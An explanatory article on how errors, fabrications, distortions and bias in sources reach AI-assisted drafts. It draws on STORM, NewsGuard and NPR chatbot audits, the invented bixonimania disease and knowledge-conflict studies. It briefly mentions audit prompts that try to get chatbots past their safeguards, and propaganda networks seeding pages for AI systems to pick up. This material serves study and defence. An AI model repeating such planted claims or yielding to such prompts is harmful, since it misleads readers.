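# Errors and slant in source material for AI-assisted writing: how they reach the text and how to limit them

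## How a fault in a source becomes a fault in the text

A writer working from sources with a language model gives it reference material, such as a researcher's notes, a company's files or web search results, and asks it to draft a text from them. A language model is a program that continues text using patterns learned from a very large body of writing. If a document contains a mistake or leaves out half of a story, the draft can repeat the mistake or omission while citing the document correctly.

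An AI-assisted draft draws on the model's stored knowledge and its context. Stored knowledge is what the model learned in training and can state without consulting a document. Research papers call it parametric knowledge because it sits in the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The context is all the text the model can see while it writes, including the instructions and the reference material. *Assisting in Writing Wikipedia-like Articles From Scratch with Large Language Models* (Shao, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) identifies missing detail and invented content as weaknesses of writing from stored knowledge alone, particularly on obscure topics.

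In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), the system searches a collection of documents or the web and places the passages it finds in the context, and the model writes its answer from them. *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) states that this reduces invented content but does not eliminate it. The survey *SoK* (2026) reports that rates of hallucination (false or unsupported content) still reached 33% in legal research tools that use RAG. One reason is that the model can answer from its training instead of from the documents, which *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) calls "parametric leakage".

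A research agent, which companies often sell as "deep research", plans, runs searches, reads the results and writes a long cited report over many steps.

### Four faults that look alike

Suppose a model receives this paragraph from an invented newspaper about an invented tram line:

> The Harwick tram opened in March 2019 and carries about 9,000 passengers a day. The city's transport office believes it may have reduced car traffic in the centre. Construction ran eleven months late. The head of the building firm, who settled a tax dispute in 2011, did not reply to questions.

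Suppose also that the tram actually opened in May 2019 and that the rest of the paragraph is true. The project came in under budget, which other newspapers reported but this one left out. Four sentences that a model might write from the paragraph each go wrong in a different way.

| Sentence in the draft | Does the paragraph support it? | Is it true? | Fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tram opened in March 2019. | Yes | No | Inherited error |
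| The tram line has fourteen stops. | No, it contains nothing about stops | Perhaps | Fabrication |
| The tram has reduced car traffic in the centre. | No, only that it "may have" | Perhaps | Distortion |
| Construction ran eleven months late under a firm whose head had settled a tax dispute. | Yes | Yes | Inherited informational bias |

An inherited error is a false statement that the output repeats accurately from a source. For example, if a newspaper wrongly dates an event to March and the output repeats that date, a reader who checks the newspaper will find March there too. Only evidence from elsewhere can show that the date is wrong.

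A fabrication is a statement that no supplied source supports. It may still be true, since the model's training data may have included a Harwick timetable, and fourteen may be the right number. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* counts such an answer as a violation whether or not it is correct. Models often reproduce public facts accurately from training, so a test that scores only accuracy will not detect that they are answering without support from the sources. When a model does the same with a fact it did not learn in training, it confidently makes up an answer.

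Distortion is a misstatement of a sound source, often a slight one. In one case from *Retromorphic Testing with Hierarchical Verification for Hallucination Detection in RAG* (2026), the source had 100 people in total and the model wrote "100 passengers and 5 crew". In another, the model turned a tentative discussion of whether a fraternity could sue *Rolling Stone* for defamation into definite statements about the fraternity's legal position. People also overlook these changes. The paper's refined annotations show at least one unsupported passage in 676 cases where the original annotators of a test set had marked nothing.

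Informational bias is slant that comes from which true facts a writer includes, leaves out or stresses. *In Plain Sight* (Fan, White and colleagues, 2019) introduced the term for tangential, speculative or background information that serves to sway readers' opinions of the people in the news. Annotators marked the biased passages in coverage of 100 events, with one article on each event from Fox News, the *New York Times* and the *Huffington Post*. Of the 1,727 passages they marked, 72% were informational bias and the rest were loaded wording. Almost half of the informational passages were in quotations.

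The annotators often could not settle a case from one article, so they checked whether the other two outlets carried the same detail. If one did, the detail was probably relevant. Even so, two annotators working alone agreed poorly on which informational passages to mark (an overlap score of 0.34 out of 1), so the category's boundaries are unclear. *Can RAG-Based QA Stay Neutral?* (2026) applies the idea to answers that models write from political news. It counts a fact that appears on only one side as biased if including, omitting or stressing it may sway the reader. Unlike Fan and colleagues' definition, this one does not require a purpose, so it suits a model, which can repeat the tax dispute without having one.

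### Faithful and false

Faithfulness is agreement between the output and the supplied sources, whether or not those sources are true. It is convenient to measure because the checker needs only the draft and the documents. *Orbit AI* (2026), an evaluation of systems that answer questions from company files, scores faithfulness separately from correctness and notes that a response can be faithful but incorrect. Its examples of this are partial answers and needless refusals, not answers based on false documents.

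*The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (2026) defines the distinction exactly. An answer fails on faithfulness if it contains any claim that does not follow from the reference text. It fails on factual correctness if it contains any claim that the reference contradicts or that someone can check and find untrue. The paper focuses on true details missing from the reference, which fail on faithfulness but pass on factual correctness. Under the same definitions, the March date passes on faithfulness because it follows from the newspaper paragraph, but fails on factual correctness because someone can check it and find it untrue.

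Some research deliberately excludes this reverse case. The labelling rules in *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness* (2025) assume that the source document does not contradict knowledge of the world. That assumption is sensible for studying summaries, but scores under these rules, however high, do not measure errors inherited from the source.

Faithfulness to the cited sources can rise while the choice of sources gets worse. In *On-Device Deep Research at 4B* (2026), a small model wrote reports in which it either had to cite the right papers or cited whatever its own search had found. When the model could see only 400 characters of each source, the reports built on its own search scored higher on faithfulness (0.446 against 0.367), because more of their claims matched the papers they cited, whether or not those were the right papers. With longer extracts, both kinds of report scored about 0.58.

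*Wiki Live Challenge* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) measured both kinds of failure in research agents from December 2025. It compared each agent's article with the pages the agent had cited and with a recent Wikipedia "Good Article", one that has passed a review by Wikipedia editors. OpenAI's o3 Deep Research contradicted its own cited pages in 3.95% of statements and the Wikipedia article in 9.12%. For Gemini-3-pro Deep Research, the figures were 4.23% and 7.62%. All nine systems with both measurements contradicted the Wikipedia article more often than their cited pages. Part of that gap probably comes from agents faithfully reporting mistaken pages. How much is unknown, because agents also write sentences without citations and Wikipedia has errors of its own.

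### What a correct citation adds

Citations let readers check claims, but most readers do not. In a study by Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, 303 people asked a chatbot their own questions and hovered over the citations for 193 of 1,976 answers, just under 10%. *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026) reports a user study in which hovering and clicking both stayed below 25% on every chatbot, while satisfaction remained high.

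The mere presence of a citation still has an effect. Ding and colleagues found that answers with citations earned more trust, though random citations earned less than relevant ones. Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, ran a larger experiment with 4,927 people, a sample representative of US adults. Reference links raised trust in AI search results, and it made no difference whether the links were valid or broken and invented. (People trusted AI search less than ordinary search overall, even with identical text.)

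Other evidence suggests that the effect is small. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) showed 5,151 people a chatbot answer about gardening, mathematics or medicine. Source labels had only small effects on first impressions, often no different from showing no label. However, participants saw a screenshot with source icons and had no links to open.

Checking sources may not protect readers from an inherited error. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), 308 people answered factual questions with help from a chatbot that was wrong half the time. When a wrong answer came without an explanation, 78.2% of participants went along with it. Adding real and mostly accurate sources brought that down to 68.2%, even though 189 of the 308 never clicked a link. Forty-five participants wrote that they had overruled the chatbot when its answer conflicted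 with the links. An inherited error creates no such conflict, because the source contains the same error. A careful reader who opens the newspaper and finds March 2019 there too comes away more confident. This is an inference, since none of these experiments was designed to pair a false answer with a real page containing the same falsehood, but it follows closely from what the participants described.

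### STORM, an early authoring system

In 2024 a group at Stanford released STORM, a system that writes a Wikipedia-like article when given only a topic. Its language model first lists related topics, and the system fetches the tables of contents of their Wikipedia articles. The model uses these to generate up to five perspectives, each an imaginary editor with particular interests, and the system adds one more who covers the basic facts. The system then runs a simulated interview of up to five rounds for each perspective. In each round, the model generates a question in the role of a Wikipedia writer, turns it into web searches, and uses the results to answer in the role of an expert. These interviews gathered about 100 different sources per article.

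Next, the model drafts an outline from stored knowledge alone and revises it using the interviews. It then writes each section separately, from the sources that best match the section's headings. Finally, it removes repetition and adds a summary at the top.

A filter was supposed to keep untrustworthy websites out of the interviews. Bayer reported in *STORM*, a review for the Wikipedia newspaper *The Signpost*, that the published code excluded only sites that Wikipedia's editors had listed as generally unreliable, deprecated or blacklisted. Bayer's test article on the German Press Council cited pages about Luxembourg's press council and the German Ethics Council.

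Shao and colleagues recruited ten Wikipedia editors, each with at least 500 edits and more than a year of experience, to compare STORM with a simpler RAG system that also wrote from an outline. The editors read pairs of articles on 20 topics. They preferred STORM's articles in 26 of 40 judgments and rated them better organised (4.00 against 3.25 on a seven-point scale). The two systems scored about the same on verifiability. All ten editors agreed that STORM could help them prepare to write.

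Seven of the ten also called the articles "emotional" or "unneutral". Shao and colleagues attributed this mainly to the web sources, many of them promotional, and called the problem "source bias transfer". Such bias can pass a citation check. For example, an article on the film *Gehraiyaan* mentioned a festival screening, "highlighting the power of stories in reshaping narratives about communities". One editor granted that the source technically contained this but still found it promotional. Shao and colleagues based their diagnosis on comments like this one and did not test it by rerunning the system on neutral sources. Another editor complained that the article on Lahaina, in Hawaii, used the word "significant" 17 times, which may be due to the model rather than the sources.

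STORM's articles also contained distortions, and an automatic check found that about 15% of sentences were not supported by their citations. One of the researchers checked a sample by hand and found that the most common cause was a bad inference that joined separate pieces of information. Another cause was loose paraphrase. One article described the Crimean Bridge as "completed in June 2020", but the cited page reported only that freight trains started that month, half a year after the first scheduled passenger train.

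Later systems use far stronger models, but most still do poorly on neutrality. Wang and colleagues had a model compare each agent's article with the Wikipedia article, and a system's score rose each time its article won. On the neutrality criteria, nine of the eleven systems scored below 28, and the best scored 54.20.

### Where a fault can enter or be stopped

The Harwick paragraph passes through several steps before it reaches a reader. Someone has to choose it as a source, and STORM's filter had a limited effect at this step. A person or a program then gives it to the model, alone or with other documents, and with or without a warning about its quality. If another newspaper gives the May date, the sources conflict, and the model may report both dates, pick one or use its stored knowledge. If another newspaper gives the budget figure, the model can include it in the draft, which weakens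 the slant.

Corroboration means testing a claim against evidence independent of the source that first supplied it. This step is the most likely to catch the March date, as long as the second newspaper did not copy the first. A research agent repeats all these steps, and *SoK* describes how a false claim in an intermediate text can become context for later searches and become more entrenched with each round, so where a check is placed matters as much as how good it is. The last step is to check the finished draft. Comparing it with the newspaper paragraph will expose the fourteen stops and the missing "may have", but not the March date or the tax dispute.

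## Choosing and screening the sources

A chatbot with web search picks its own sources, so audits of chatbots give some idea of how often unreliable pages get through when nobody screens them. NewsGuard, an American company that rates the reliability of news sites, has run such audits since 2024. For each audit, its analysts take ten false claims spreading online and write three prompts about each, according to NewsGuard's *AI False Claims Monitor*. One prompt asks about the claim neutrally, another assumes it is true and asks for details, and the third tries to make the chatbot produce misinformation, sometimes with instructions for getting around its safeguards. The analysts score each of the 30 answers as a debunk, a non-response or misinformation. An answer that repeats the claim with a warning still counts as misinformation.

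NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) reports that the ten leading chatbots repeated false claims in response to 18% of prompts in August 2024 and 35% in August 2025, while refusals fell from 31% to zero. NewsGuard attributes the rise to chatbots gaining live web search, no longer declining to answer, and treating unreliable pages as credible. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) adds that the same changes made the chatbots more accurate on some prompts.

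| NewsGuard audit | Repeated the false claim | Did not answer | Debunked it |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | 18% | 31% | 51% |
| July 2025 | 20% | 5% | 75% |
| August 2025 | 35% | 0% | 65% |

The near-doubling overstates how much worse the chatbots became at telling true from false. In 2024 they answered 69% of the prompts and got about a quarter of those answers wrong (18 out of 69). A year later they answered everything and got 35% wrong. They also debunked more often, so their failure rate fell from 49% to 35% on the broader measure that NewsGuard (2025) also reports, which counts refusals as failures. But the narrower measure, which counts only false answers, matters more for someone drafting a text, because a false answer goes into the draft, while a refusal leaves a gap the writer can see.

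Ten claims is a small sample, and the results vary a lot. The rate rose by 15 points between July and August 2025, almost as much as over the whole year. NewsGuard's *July 2025 — AI False Claim Monitor* (2025) suggests that July's result was good because the news was quieter than in June, when events moved faster than the fact-checks that chatbots could find. NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) gives a rate of just over 28% for January 2026. Scores for single chatbots are based on 30 answers each. In August 2025, The Decoder, a news site about AI, listed Claude at 10% (three false answers) and Inflection's chatbot at 57% (17 false answers).

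### A milder headline from a similar result

NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) reports that the chatbots did "surprisingly well". In mid-July 2026, NPR and NewsGuard put 30 questions to six chatbots about 15 false stories that Russia, China, Iran or their allies had spread since December 2025. For each story, they asked one neutral question and one that assumed the story was true. For example, after Russia shelled a historic Ukrainian monastery and pro-Kremlin outlets blamed Ukraine, they asked why Ukraine had bombed it. Every chatbot that was asked this question rejected its premise.

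NPR scored each answer on whether it opened by correcting the claim, whether its body accurately analysed the premise or its sourcing, and whether it reached the right conclusion. NPR counted an answer as a debunk if it met all three criteria, a complete failure if it met none, and muddled otherwise. The chatbots debunked the claim in about three-quarters of the questions.

NewsGuard found something similar in a separate test the same month. Lin and Blachez (2026), in *Chinese State-Sponsored Content Dominates the Mandarin Media Ecosystem*, tested 11 chatbots on ten pro-China claims and excluded hostile prompts from the main figures. The chatbots repeated false claims in 24% of their English answers. The two tests used different claims and chatbots, and NPR's remaining quarter includes muddled answers, but much of the contrast between the reports comes from their framing. The digital literacy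 expert Mike Caulfield told NPR that a teacher would be delighted if students got three-quarters of such questions right. An editor, however, would be unhappy to have to retract a quarter of a draft's claims.

The wording of the prompts explains some of the remaining difference from the 35% of August 2025. A third of the prompts in that audit were attempts to extract misinformation, and few writers use a chatbot that way. Time also matters, because NPR's oldest stories had been circulating for seven months, long enough for fact-checkers to write about them.

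NPR also compared the chatbots with ordinary search and found that the chatbots left the falsehood unchallenged less often than the search pages did. The test was generous to search, because a page of results failed only if every relevant link repeated the falsehood uncritically, and a reader could still click the wrong link on a page that passed. The AI summaries above search results failed more often than the links below them. Google's summaries debunked most of the claims, Bing's failed to debunk most, and DuckDuckGo's fell in between. These results cover different sets of questions, because Bing showed a summary for fewer than half of the questions and Google for all but three. Google objected that the questions were rare and that many of the "failed" answers gave useful context and links.

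Not every false answer in these tests came from a bad page, because a model can also make something up or rely on its stored knowledge. But NPR found that Claude's answers cited state-aligned sites more often when it failed to debunk a story than when it succeeded. Those sites may have misled it, or the hardest stories may have been the ones that few other sites had covered.

From February 2026, reporters at Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, asked three Gemini models, Grok and ChatGPT a neutral question about each false claim shortly before publishing their fact-check of it, and again afterwards. In five months they recorded 39 major errors, 33 before publication and six after it. The charity does not give the total number of questions, so an error rate cannot be calculated. Of the 33 early errors, 27 concerned pictures or video, such as an AI-generated view from an aircraft window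 that several models identified as real. The reporters had often supplied links to social media posts instead of the image files, and OpenAI argued that this affected the results. Google objected that the models were out of date and that the charity had reached them through a channel for developers. When Google later asked its public chatbot about the same claims, the chatbot consistently debunked them, but the fact-checks were already online by then.

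A model can cite an unreliable page as evidence, as one of the text errors shows. A Gemini model correctly said there were no reports that Prince William had challenged London's mayor over the city's priorities. It then added that King Charles had intervened in London's affairs, and linked to fake news articles to support the claim.

All these tests start from claims that someone already knew to be false, so they do not show how often an ordinary answer is wrong. Public broadcasters in 18 countries tried to measure that in 2025 by having journalists review more than 3,000 answers that four chatbots gave about the news. Tech Brew's *News summaries from AI chatbots have major accuracy problems* (2025) reports that 45% of the answers had at least one significant problem, with sourcing problems in 31% and factual inaccuracies in 20%. A study by the company Forum AI found a higher rate of factual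 errors, nearly 36%, in answers about elections, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026). Neither study's figures distinguish between errors that came from a source and errors that the model introduced.

NewsGuard has a commercial interest in its findings. It sells reliability ratings and offers its data to AI companies for training models and building safeguards. Evidence that chatbots cannot tell good sources from bad ones helps it sell these services, so it is worth checking how NewsGuard chose and scored its claims. The published method is reasonably sound. NPR's scoring is only a partial check because NPR took the false stories and the fact-checks from NewsGuard.

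### Bixonimania

In the best-documented case of a bad source passing every filter, Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, wanted to show her students where language models get their information. She and her team invented bixonimania, a condition in which too much blue light from screens supposedly caused sore eyes and discoloured eyelids. Two blog posts about it appeared on 15 March 2024 on Medium, a site where anyone can publish. Two preprints (papers posted before peer review) followed on 26 April and 6 May, according to Genetic Literacy Project's *Bixonimania* (2026).

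The team filled the preprints with warnings. Osmanovic Thunström explains in Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably* that the lead author's name, Lazljiv Izgubljenovic, translates roughly as "the Lying Loser" and that his university and its city do not exist. The methods section said that the whole paper and its 50 patients were made up. The acknowledgements thanked colleagues on the Starship Enterprise, and some of the funding supposedly came from the Sideshow Bob Foundation, named after a villain in *The Simpsons*.

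Chatbots began to describe the disease almost at once. Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake* quotes answers from April 2024. Microsoft's Copilot called bixonimania "an intriguing and relatively rare condition", Gemini attributed it to excessive blue light, and ChatGPT told users whether their symptoms might fit. Some of the questions named the disease, while others only described discoloured eyelids. Osmanovic Thunström recalls that a chatbot would first suggest conjunctivitis, allergies and other real conditions, and bixonimania only after the user had ruled those out.

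The first preprint appeared on 26 April, so these answers either came within days of it or were based only on the blog posts. That is very fast for a document to enter a model's training data, which suggests that at least some of the chatbots found the pages through live search, though Osmanovic Thunström designed the exercise to show how training data spreads. Searching for the disease in any medical reference work would have stopped the error here, because even a rare eye condition would be documented in more than two blog posts.

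The check became even easier once the preprints were online, because a person only had to read one preprint's methods section or acknowledgements. An automated system could have searched for the author's university and found no trace of it outside the paper.

*‘Bixonimania’ Is a Fake Disease* reports that three researchers at a medical institute in India then cited the preprints as legitimate sources in *Cureus*, a peer-reviewed journal published by Springer Nature. Their paper described bixonimania as an emerging condition. Osmanovic Thunström suspects that people increasingly compile references with AI tools and do not read them, and the newsletter aicentral reports that she explains this citation the same way. The researchers or a reviewer could have caught the error by opening the reference. According to Osmanovic Thunström, the citation made the disease look more real to the chatbots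 because a peer-reviewed journal now mentioned it.

*Cureus* retracted the paper in March 2026, after the journal *Nature* asked about it, and the preprint server has removed both preprints. A writer could then have caught the problem by checking whether the paper had been retracted or by searching for the disease's name, which would have turned up coverage of the hoax. Chatbots did these checks unreliably. Futurism, a technology news site, reports that ChatGPT told *Nature* in 2026 that bixonimania was "probably a made-up, fringe, or pseudoscientific label" and a few days later said that it was real.

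A widely shared thread about the hoax wrongly claimed that ChatGPT had diagnosed 40 million people with bixonimania. That figure was OpenAI's estimate of how many health questions ChatGPT receives in a day. Anyone who checked the figure's source page would have seen that it had nothing to do with the disease.

The case is a demonstration with no comparison group, and nobody knows how many people received the false advice. It was also an easy test in one respect, because the fake paper thanked the crew of the Enterprise, which someone seriously trying to deceive readers would not do. The fake was also shorter than a serious one would be, and Osmanovic Thunström made little effort to spread it.

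### Why topics with few pages are most exposed

Four documents could make bixonimania, a nonexistent disease, seem real because no other page mentioned it. Nobody writes an article to deny the existence of a disease that no one has heard of, so there is no other page to contradict the first false one.

A false page is more likely to reach the model when few sound pages match the question. Suppose a search tool gives the model ten pages, drawn at random from those that match. If 49 sound pages and one false page match, the model receives the false page one time in five, along with nine sound ones. If only the false page matches, the model receives it every time and receives nothing else. Real search tools rank pages instead of drawing them at random, which can make the false page even more likely to be included, since a page about one odd claim closely matches a question about that claim.

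Morgan Wack, who studies political persuasion at the University of Zurich, has found that AI tools give inaccurate information more often where there are many questionable sources and few reliable ones, NPR reports. Lin and Blachez found the same pattern when they audited chatbots on news about Taiwan, which few international outlets cover in detail. The chatbots repeated 35% of the false claims about Taiwan, compared with 20% of those aimed at the West.

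Language had an effect as well, though a smaller one:

| False claims repeated | Asked in English | Asked in Mandarin |
|---|---|---|
| About Taiwan | 33% | 38% |
| About the West | 15% | 25% |

One question was whether millions of Taiwanese had signed a petition to impeach their president. In English, the French company Mistral's chatbot answered that there was no credible evidence of this. In Mandarin, it said yes and cited Xinhua, China's state news agency. An earlier NewsGuard audit in seven languages (Sadeghi, Labbe and colleagues, 2025, *AI Misinformation Monitor*) found failure rates above 50% in Russian and Chinese, counting refusals as failures. By contrast, the public broadcasters' study found flaws in 45% of answers regardless of language or territory, according to DW, the German broadcaster that took part in it. This is probably because its questions were about news that public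 broadcasters cover, so sound pages existed in every language tested.

Full Fact's before-and-after questions come closest to testing what happens when a competing source appears. All the models that had called the aircraft picture real corrected their answer once the fact-check was online, and Grok and one Gemini model cited the charity's articles when they corrected other errors. But two Gemini models still said that a fake image of the Earth from the Artemis II moon mission was genuine. Grok withdrew a false quotation it had attributed to Zohran Mamdani, the mayor of New York, but then said he was not the mayor. Other outlets may have debunked the same claims that week, so Full Fact's articles may not explain all the corrections.

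A writer can often predict which parts of a subject will be thinly covered: breaking news, local affairs, small companies, minor figures, rare diseases and anything covered mainly in a language the search did not use. These need more careful checking than the central facts of a well-known topic. Searching in the local language sometimes turns up a competing account that the first search missed. Caulfield told NPR that a chatbot had found and summarised for him the only published debunking of some conspiracy theories, which was in Turkish.

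### Screening a document

The most useful thing to do with an unfamiliar page is to leave it and check what other sources say about it. Sam Wineburg and Sarah McGrew showed this in *Lateral Reading and the Nature of Expertise* (2019) by watching ten historians, ten professional fact-checkers and 25 Stanford undergraduates judge live websites. One task compared articles from the American Academy of Pediatrics, the main professional body for children's doctors in the United States, and the American College of Pediatricians, a much smaller group that had split from it over adoption by same-sex couples. Both sites look professional. Most of the students judged the College's site more reliable, the historians were divided, and all the fact-checkers chose the Academy's.

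The students and many of the historians read vertically, which means they stayed on the page and judged it by its logo, layout, references and web address. The fact-checkers read laterally. They glanced at the page, then opened new browser tabs to look up who was behind it, and so reached better conclusions in less time while reading less of the site. The study was small, and fact-checkers differ from students in other ways too. But vertical reading has become even less reliable since then, because a language model can give any page fluent prose and plausible references. Models may also be poor vertical readers. One researcher quoted in *‘Bixonimania’ Is a Fake Disease* says that their error rates go up when a text looks as though a doctor wrote it.

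Lateral reading means searching for a page's author, publisher and institution, excluding the page's own site from the results. An encyclopedia entry, a news report about the organisation or a critical review will usually show what kind of source it is. A research agent can run the same searches if instructed to, but agents normally search for the claim, which brings up more pages that repeat it.

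A search for information about a source sometimes finds nothing. That is a strong reason to distrust a source that claims to be a university, but it is normal for a local newspaper or a young researcher. The writer should treat a document from either of these as unconfirmed and use it only for matters its author was in a position to know about.

Once it is clear who wrote a page, the next question is what they gain if readers believe it. A source with an interest can still be right. A company knows its own products better than anyone else, and NewsGuard's counts are not wrong just because it sells ratings. But the interest shows what to check, which in a seller's study is how the seller chose its cases, what it counted as a failure and which results it put in the headline. The same NewsGuard audit, for example, shows a doubling or an improvement depending on how refusals are counted.

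The next check is whether the document is primary or derivative. A primary source is the study, court ruling, data or statement itself, and a derivative source reports on it. Derivative pages lose details. NewsGuard wrote that the rate of false answers had "nearly doubled", while Axios wrote that it had doubled and The Decoder wrote that chatbots were twice as likely to spread false information. The difference is slight, but such changes grow as one page copies another. A writer who keeps all three pages also has the same finding three times (a later section covers tracing a claim back to its origin). Where the primary source is available, it should replace the reports in the reference material. A report is worth keeping only if it adds something, such as criticism from an outside expert.

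Checking the primary source also exposes impersonation. NPR asked chatbots whether thousands of wounded Ukrainian soldiers had stayed in France illegally after medical treatment. Meta AI replied that the claim came from the French magazine *Le Point*. The magazine had published no such story, but pro-Russian sites had spread a video that imitated its branding. In the sixth paragraph of its answer, Meta AI said it could find no official confirmation. Checking the magazine's own website would have been more useful to the reader than this caveat.

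The model can help screen sources. In NPR's test, ChatGPT flagged that the figures for the Taiwanese petition seemed to come from Chinese state media and affiliated accounts rather than an audited count. Caulfield recommends asking a chatbot to try again, this time looking at the evidence and the sources, and says the second answer is usually better. This claim rests on expert experience rather than measurement. A second attempt takes one extra prompt, but it cannot help much when the only pages on the subject are false.

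### Outdated and retracted pages

An outdated page is harder to spot than a false one because it was correct when written, and its date is the only sign of the problem. The author may be honest and expert, other pages from the same period will contain the same information, and lateral reading will confirm that the publisher is sound.

Search tools often fail to screen out outdated pages, since they match a page to the question mainly by its subject. Ouyang, Pan and colleagues measured how such pages affect models' answers in *HoH* (2025), a benchmark for RAG systems. They compared successive versions of Wikipedia to find facts that had changed, turned these into questions, and gave models outdated passages alongside current ones. The outdated passages made the answers less accurate. Models sometimes gave the old answer even though the current one was in the context, so adding a new document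 without removing the old one is not enough.

For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the charity Full Fact asked leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks. None repeated the core misinformation behind the more sensitive questions. But they sometimes presented old information as current, missed a change in a policy or figure, or gave rules for one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied everywhere. A writer who notes a document's date should therefore also note which country or region it covers.

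A page may have been published in one year and updated in another, and contain data older than both. For a figure, the date of the data is the one that matters. For example, a draft written at the end of 2026 could correctly cite NewsGuard for the claim that chatbots repeat false claims 35% of the time, but that figure is from August 2025 and would be more than a year old. The January 2026 figure was just over 28%. The July 2026 figure was 24%, but it leaves out the answers to hostile prompts, so the writer cannot simply swap one number for another. Adding "In August 2025" before the old figure keeps the sentence true, and looking for a later edition from the same publisher takes a minute. Even a page published last week may be out of date, since it may have copied its figure from a page five years old.

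Retracted papers are a special case of outdated sources. After a journal retracts a paper, copies of it and papers that cite it remain in circulation. The journal's page for the paper usually carries a retraction notice. The free-to-search Retraction Watch database collects these notices across publishers, and some reference managers automatically check a user's library against it. Preprints, blog posts and news stories rarely get such notices. Their publishers change or delete them, often with no public record.

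The check has to happen close to the time of writing. A company that saved the *Cureus* paper to its document collection in 2025 would have a copy with no warning on it, and its RAG system would keep retrieving that copy after March 2026. Anyone who maintains such a collection therefore needs to check new documents and periodically recheck the old ones.

### Site ratings and approved lists

Checking every document in this way is slow, and a research agent may read a hundred pages for one report, so a list of sites is the obvious shortcut. A blocklist excludes sites known to be bad, while an approved list admits only sites that someone has judged to be good. A reliability rating scores each site, and a system can turn the scores into either kind of list by setting a threshold.

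Blocklists stop repeat offenders with little effort. The Pravda network, for example, consists of around 150 pro-Kremlin sites that flood the internet with false stories for AI systems to pick up, so assessing each article separately makes no sense. Microsoft's Copilot stopped quoting the network's sites in March 2025, according to The Decoder. It then began citing the network's posts on VK, a Russian social media platform, so the operators did not need to set up a new site to keep being cited.

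A blocklist also misses sites that nobody has assessed yet. When Lin and Blachez asked about the Taiwanese petition in Mandarin, Copilot cited AmigoNews.net, an English-language site. The French agency that monitors foreign interference had traced it to a group of 13 fake news sites run by employees of Chinese state media. Mistral told NewsGuard that its chatbot relies on vetted websites and blacklists untrustworthy ones, yet it repeated false claims in 38% of its answers across the two languages. Mistral acknowledges that reliability varies by language and region. (STORM, the system that wrote Wikipedia-like articles, had a blocklist too, and still used promotional pages from sites that were not on it.)

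An approved list closes those gaps, but it shuts out the small specialist site that may be the only good source on an obscure subject. It also lets in everything an approved publisher prints, including its mistakes, because it rates whole sites rather than individual pages. *Cureus* was a peer-reviewed journal from a major scientific publisher, so it would have been on most lists. Medium, where bixonimania first appeared, hosts both experts and cranks, so no single rating for the site could be right.

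Excluding a bad source can also remove its legitimate uses. Xinhua is an excellent source on what the Chinese government wants people to believe about a Taiwanese petition, even though it is a poor source on how many people signed it. If a list excludes the site, a writer on Chinese policy loses the primary documents. A label such as "state media, use only for the government's position" keeps them available, but it works only if the model follows it. The section on sources that disagree covers how far models do so.

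People also dispute the ratings. NewsGuard describes its criteria as apolitical and transparent. In November 2024 Brendan Carr, who soon became chairman of the US communications regulator, accused it of belonging to a "censorship cartel" that suppressed conservative outlets. *High Level of Correspondence Across Different News Domain Quality Rating Sets* (2023) compared six sets of ratings of news sites and found that they largely agreed, which is some evidence that such scores are not arbitrary. The agreement is reassuring about the extremes of the scale, but it does not settle a dispute over one outlet near the threshold, and raters who share an outlook could agree with one another and still be unfair. A writer who uses a threshold in a politically contested subject should check which outlets it removes and be ready to explain why.

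The most serious limit of source ratings is coverage. NewsGuard has data on more than 35,000 sources, and its ratings cover 95% of online engagement with news in nine countries. But engagement measures popularity, and NewsGuard itself says propagandists place stories on low-engagement websites, where chatbots find them. Ratings are therefore scarcest on obscure subjects and outside the countries a company covers, which is also where other pages are least likely to compete with a false one. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today’s Headlines Through AI* (2026), an audit of six chatbots on emerging news, found substantial differences in accuracy between regions.

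A list of source ratings is best used to decide how closely to check each document. Known propaganda and content farms can be discarded unread, unless the propaganda is the subject. A page from a well-rated outlet on a widely covered event needs little checking beyond its date. If an unrated site is the only one reporting something, its page should go through the full checking procedure, even if the site would have scored well.

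## Giving a model a single source

A document can pass the screening and still contain a mistake. Suppose the only document in the context is the newspaper paragraph about the Harwick tram, which gives the opening date as March 2019, but the model learned the correct date, May, in training. The draft could contain either date. Researchers call this a context-memory conflict. Experiments on it since 2021 have produced results that look contradictory, mostly because they created the conflict in different ways.

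### Swapped names and rewritten passages

Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, took passages that answered a question and replaced the answer, wherever it occurred, with another name of the same kind. In one altered passage, the United States declared war on Taiwan in 1917. When they gave a model this passage and asked whom the United States had fought in the First World War, it still answered Germany.

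The models were versions of T5, an early language model, further trained to answer questions from passages. The team counted only questions that a model had answered correctly from the unaltered passage. Models trained on general questions kept the original answer despite the altered passage up to 20% of the time, and those trained on news questions up to 75%. Larger versions kept it more often. Longpre and colleagues regarded this as a fault, because a system that ignores its documents cannot keep up with changing facts. They corrected it by adding altered passages to the training data, so that the model learned to follow the passage whatever it contained. This training helps when the documents are right, but it also teaches the model to repeat their errors.

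In *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023) had each model answer a question from stored knowledge, then had ChatGPT write a complete passage supporting a different answer. One passage said that Néma was the capital of the Kingdom of France, that the royal palace stood there and that the government's website listed it as the capital. When a passage like this was the only evidence, the models usually adopted its answer. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, puts the rate at about 96%.

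Xie and colleagues also tried swapping names, and ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Google's PaLM 2 mostly kept their stored answers, probably because the rest of the passage still described the original. In their example, the passage calls London the American capital but still places the Washington Monument there. The same models behaved differently with the two kinds of passage, so how the passages were written must explain much of the contrast with the 2021 result.

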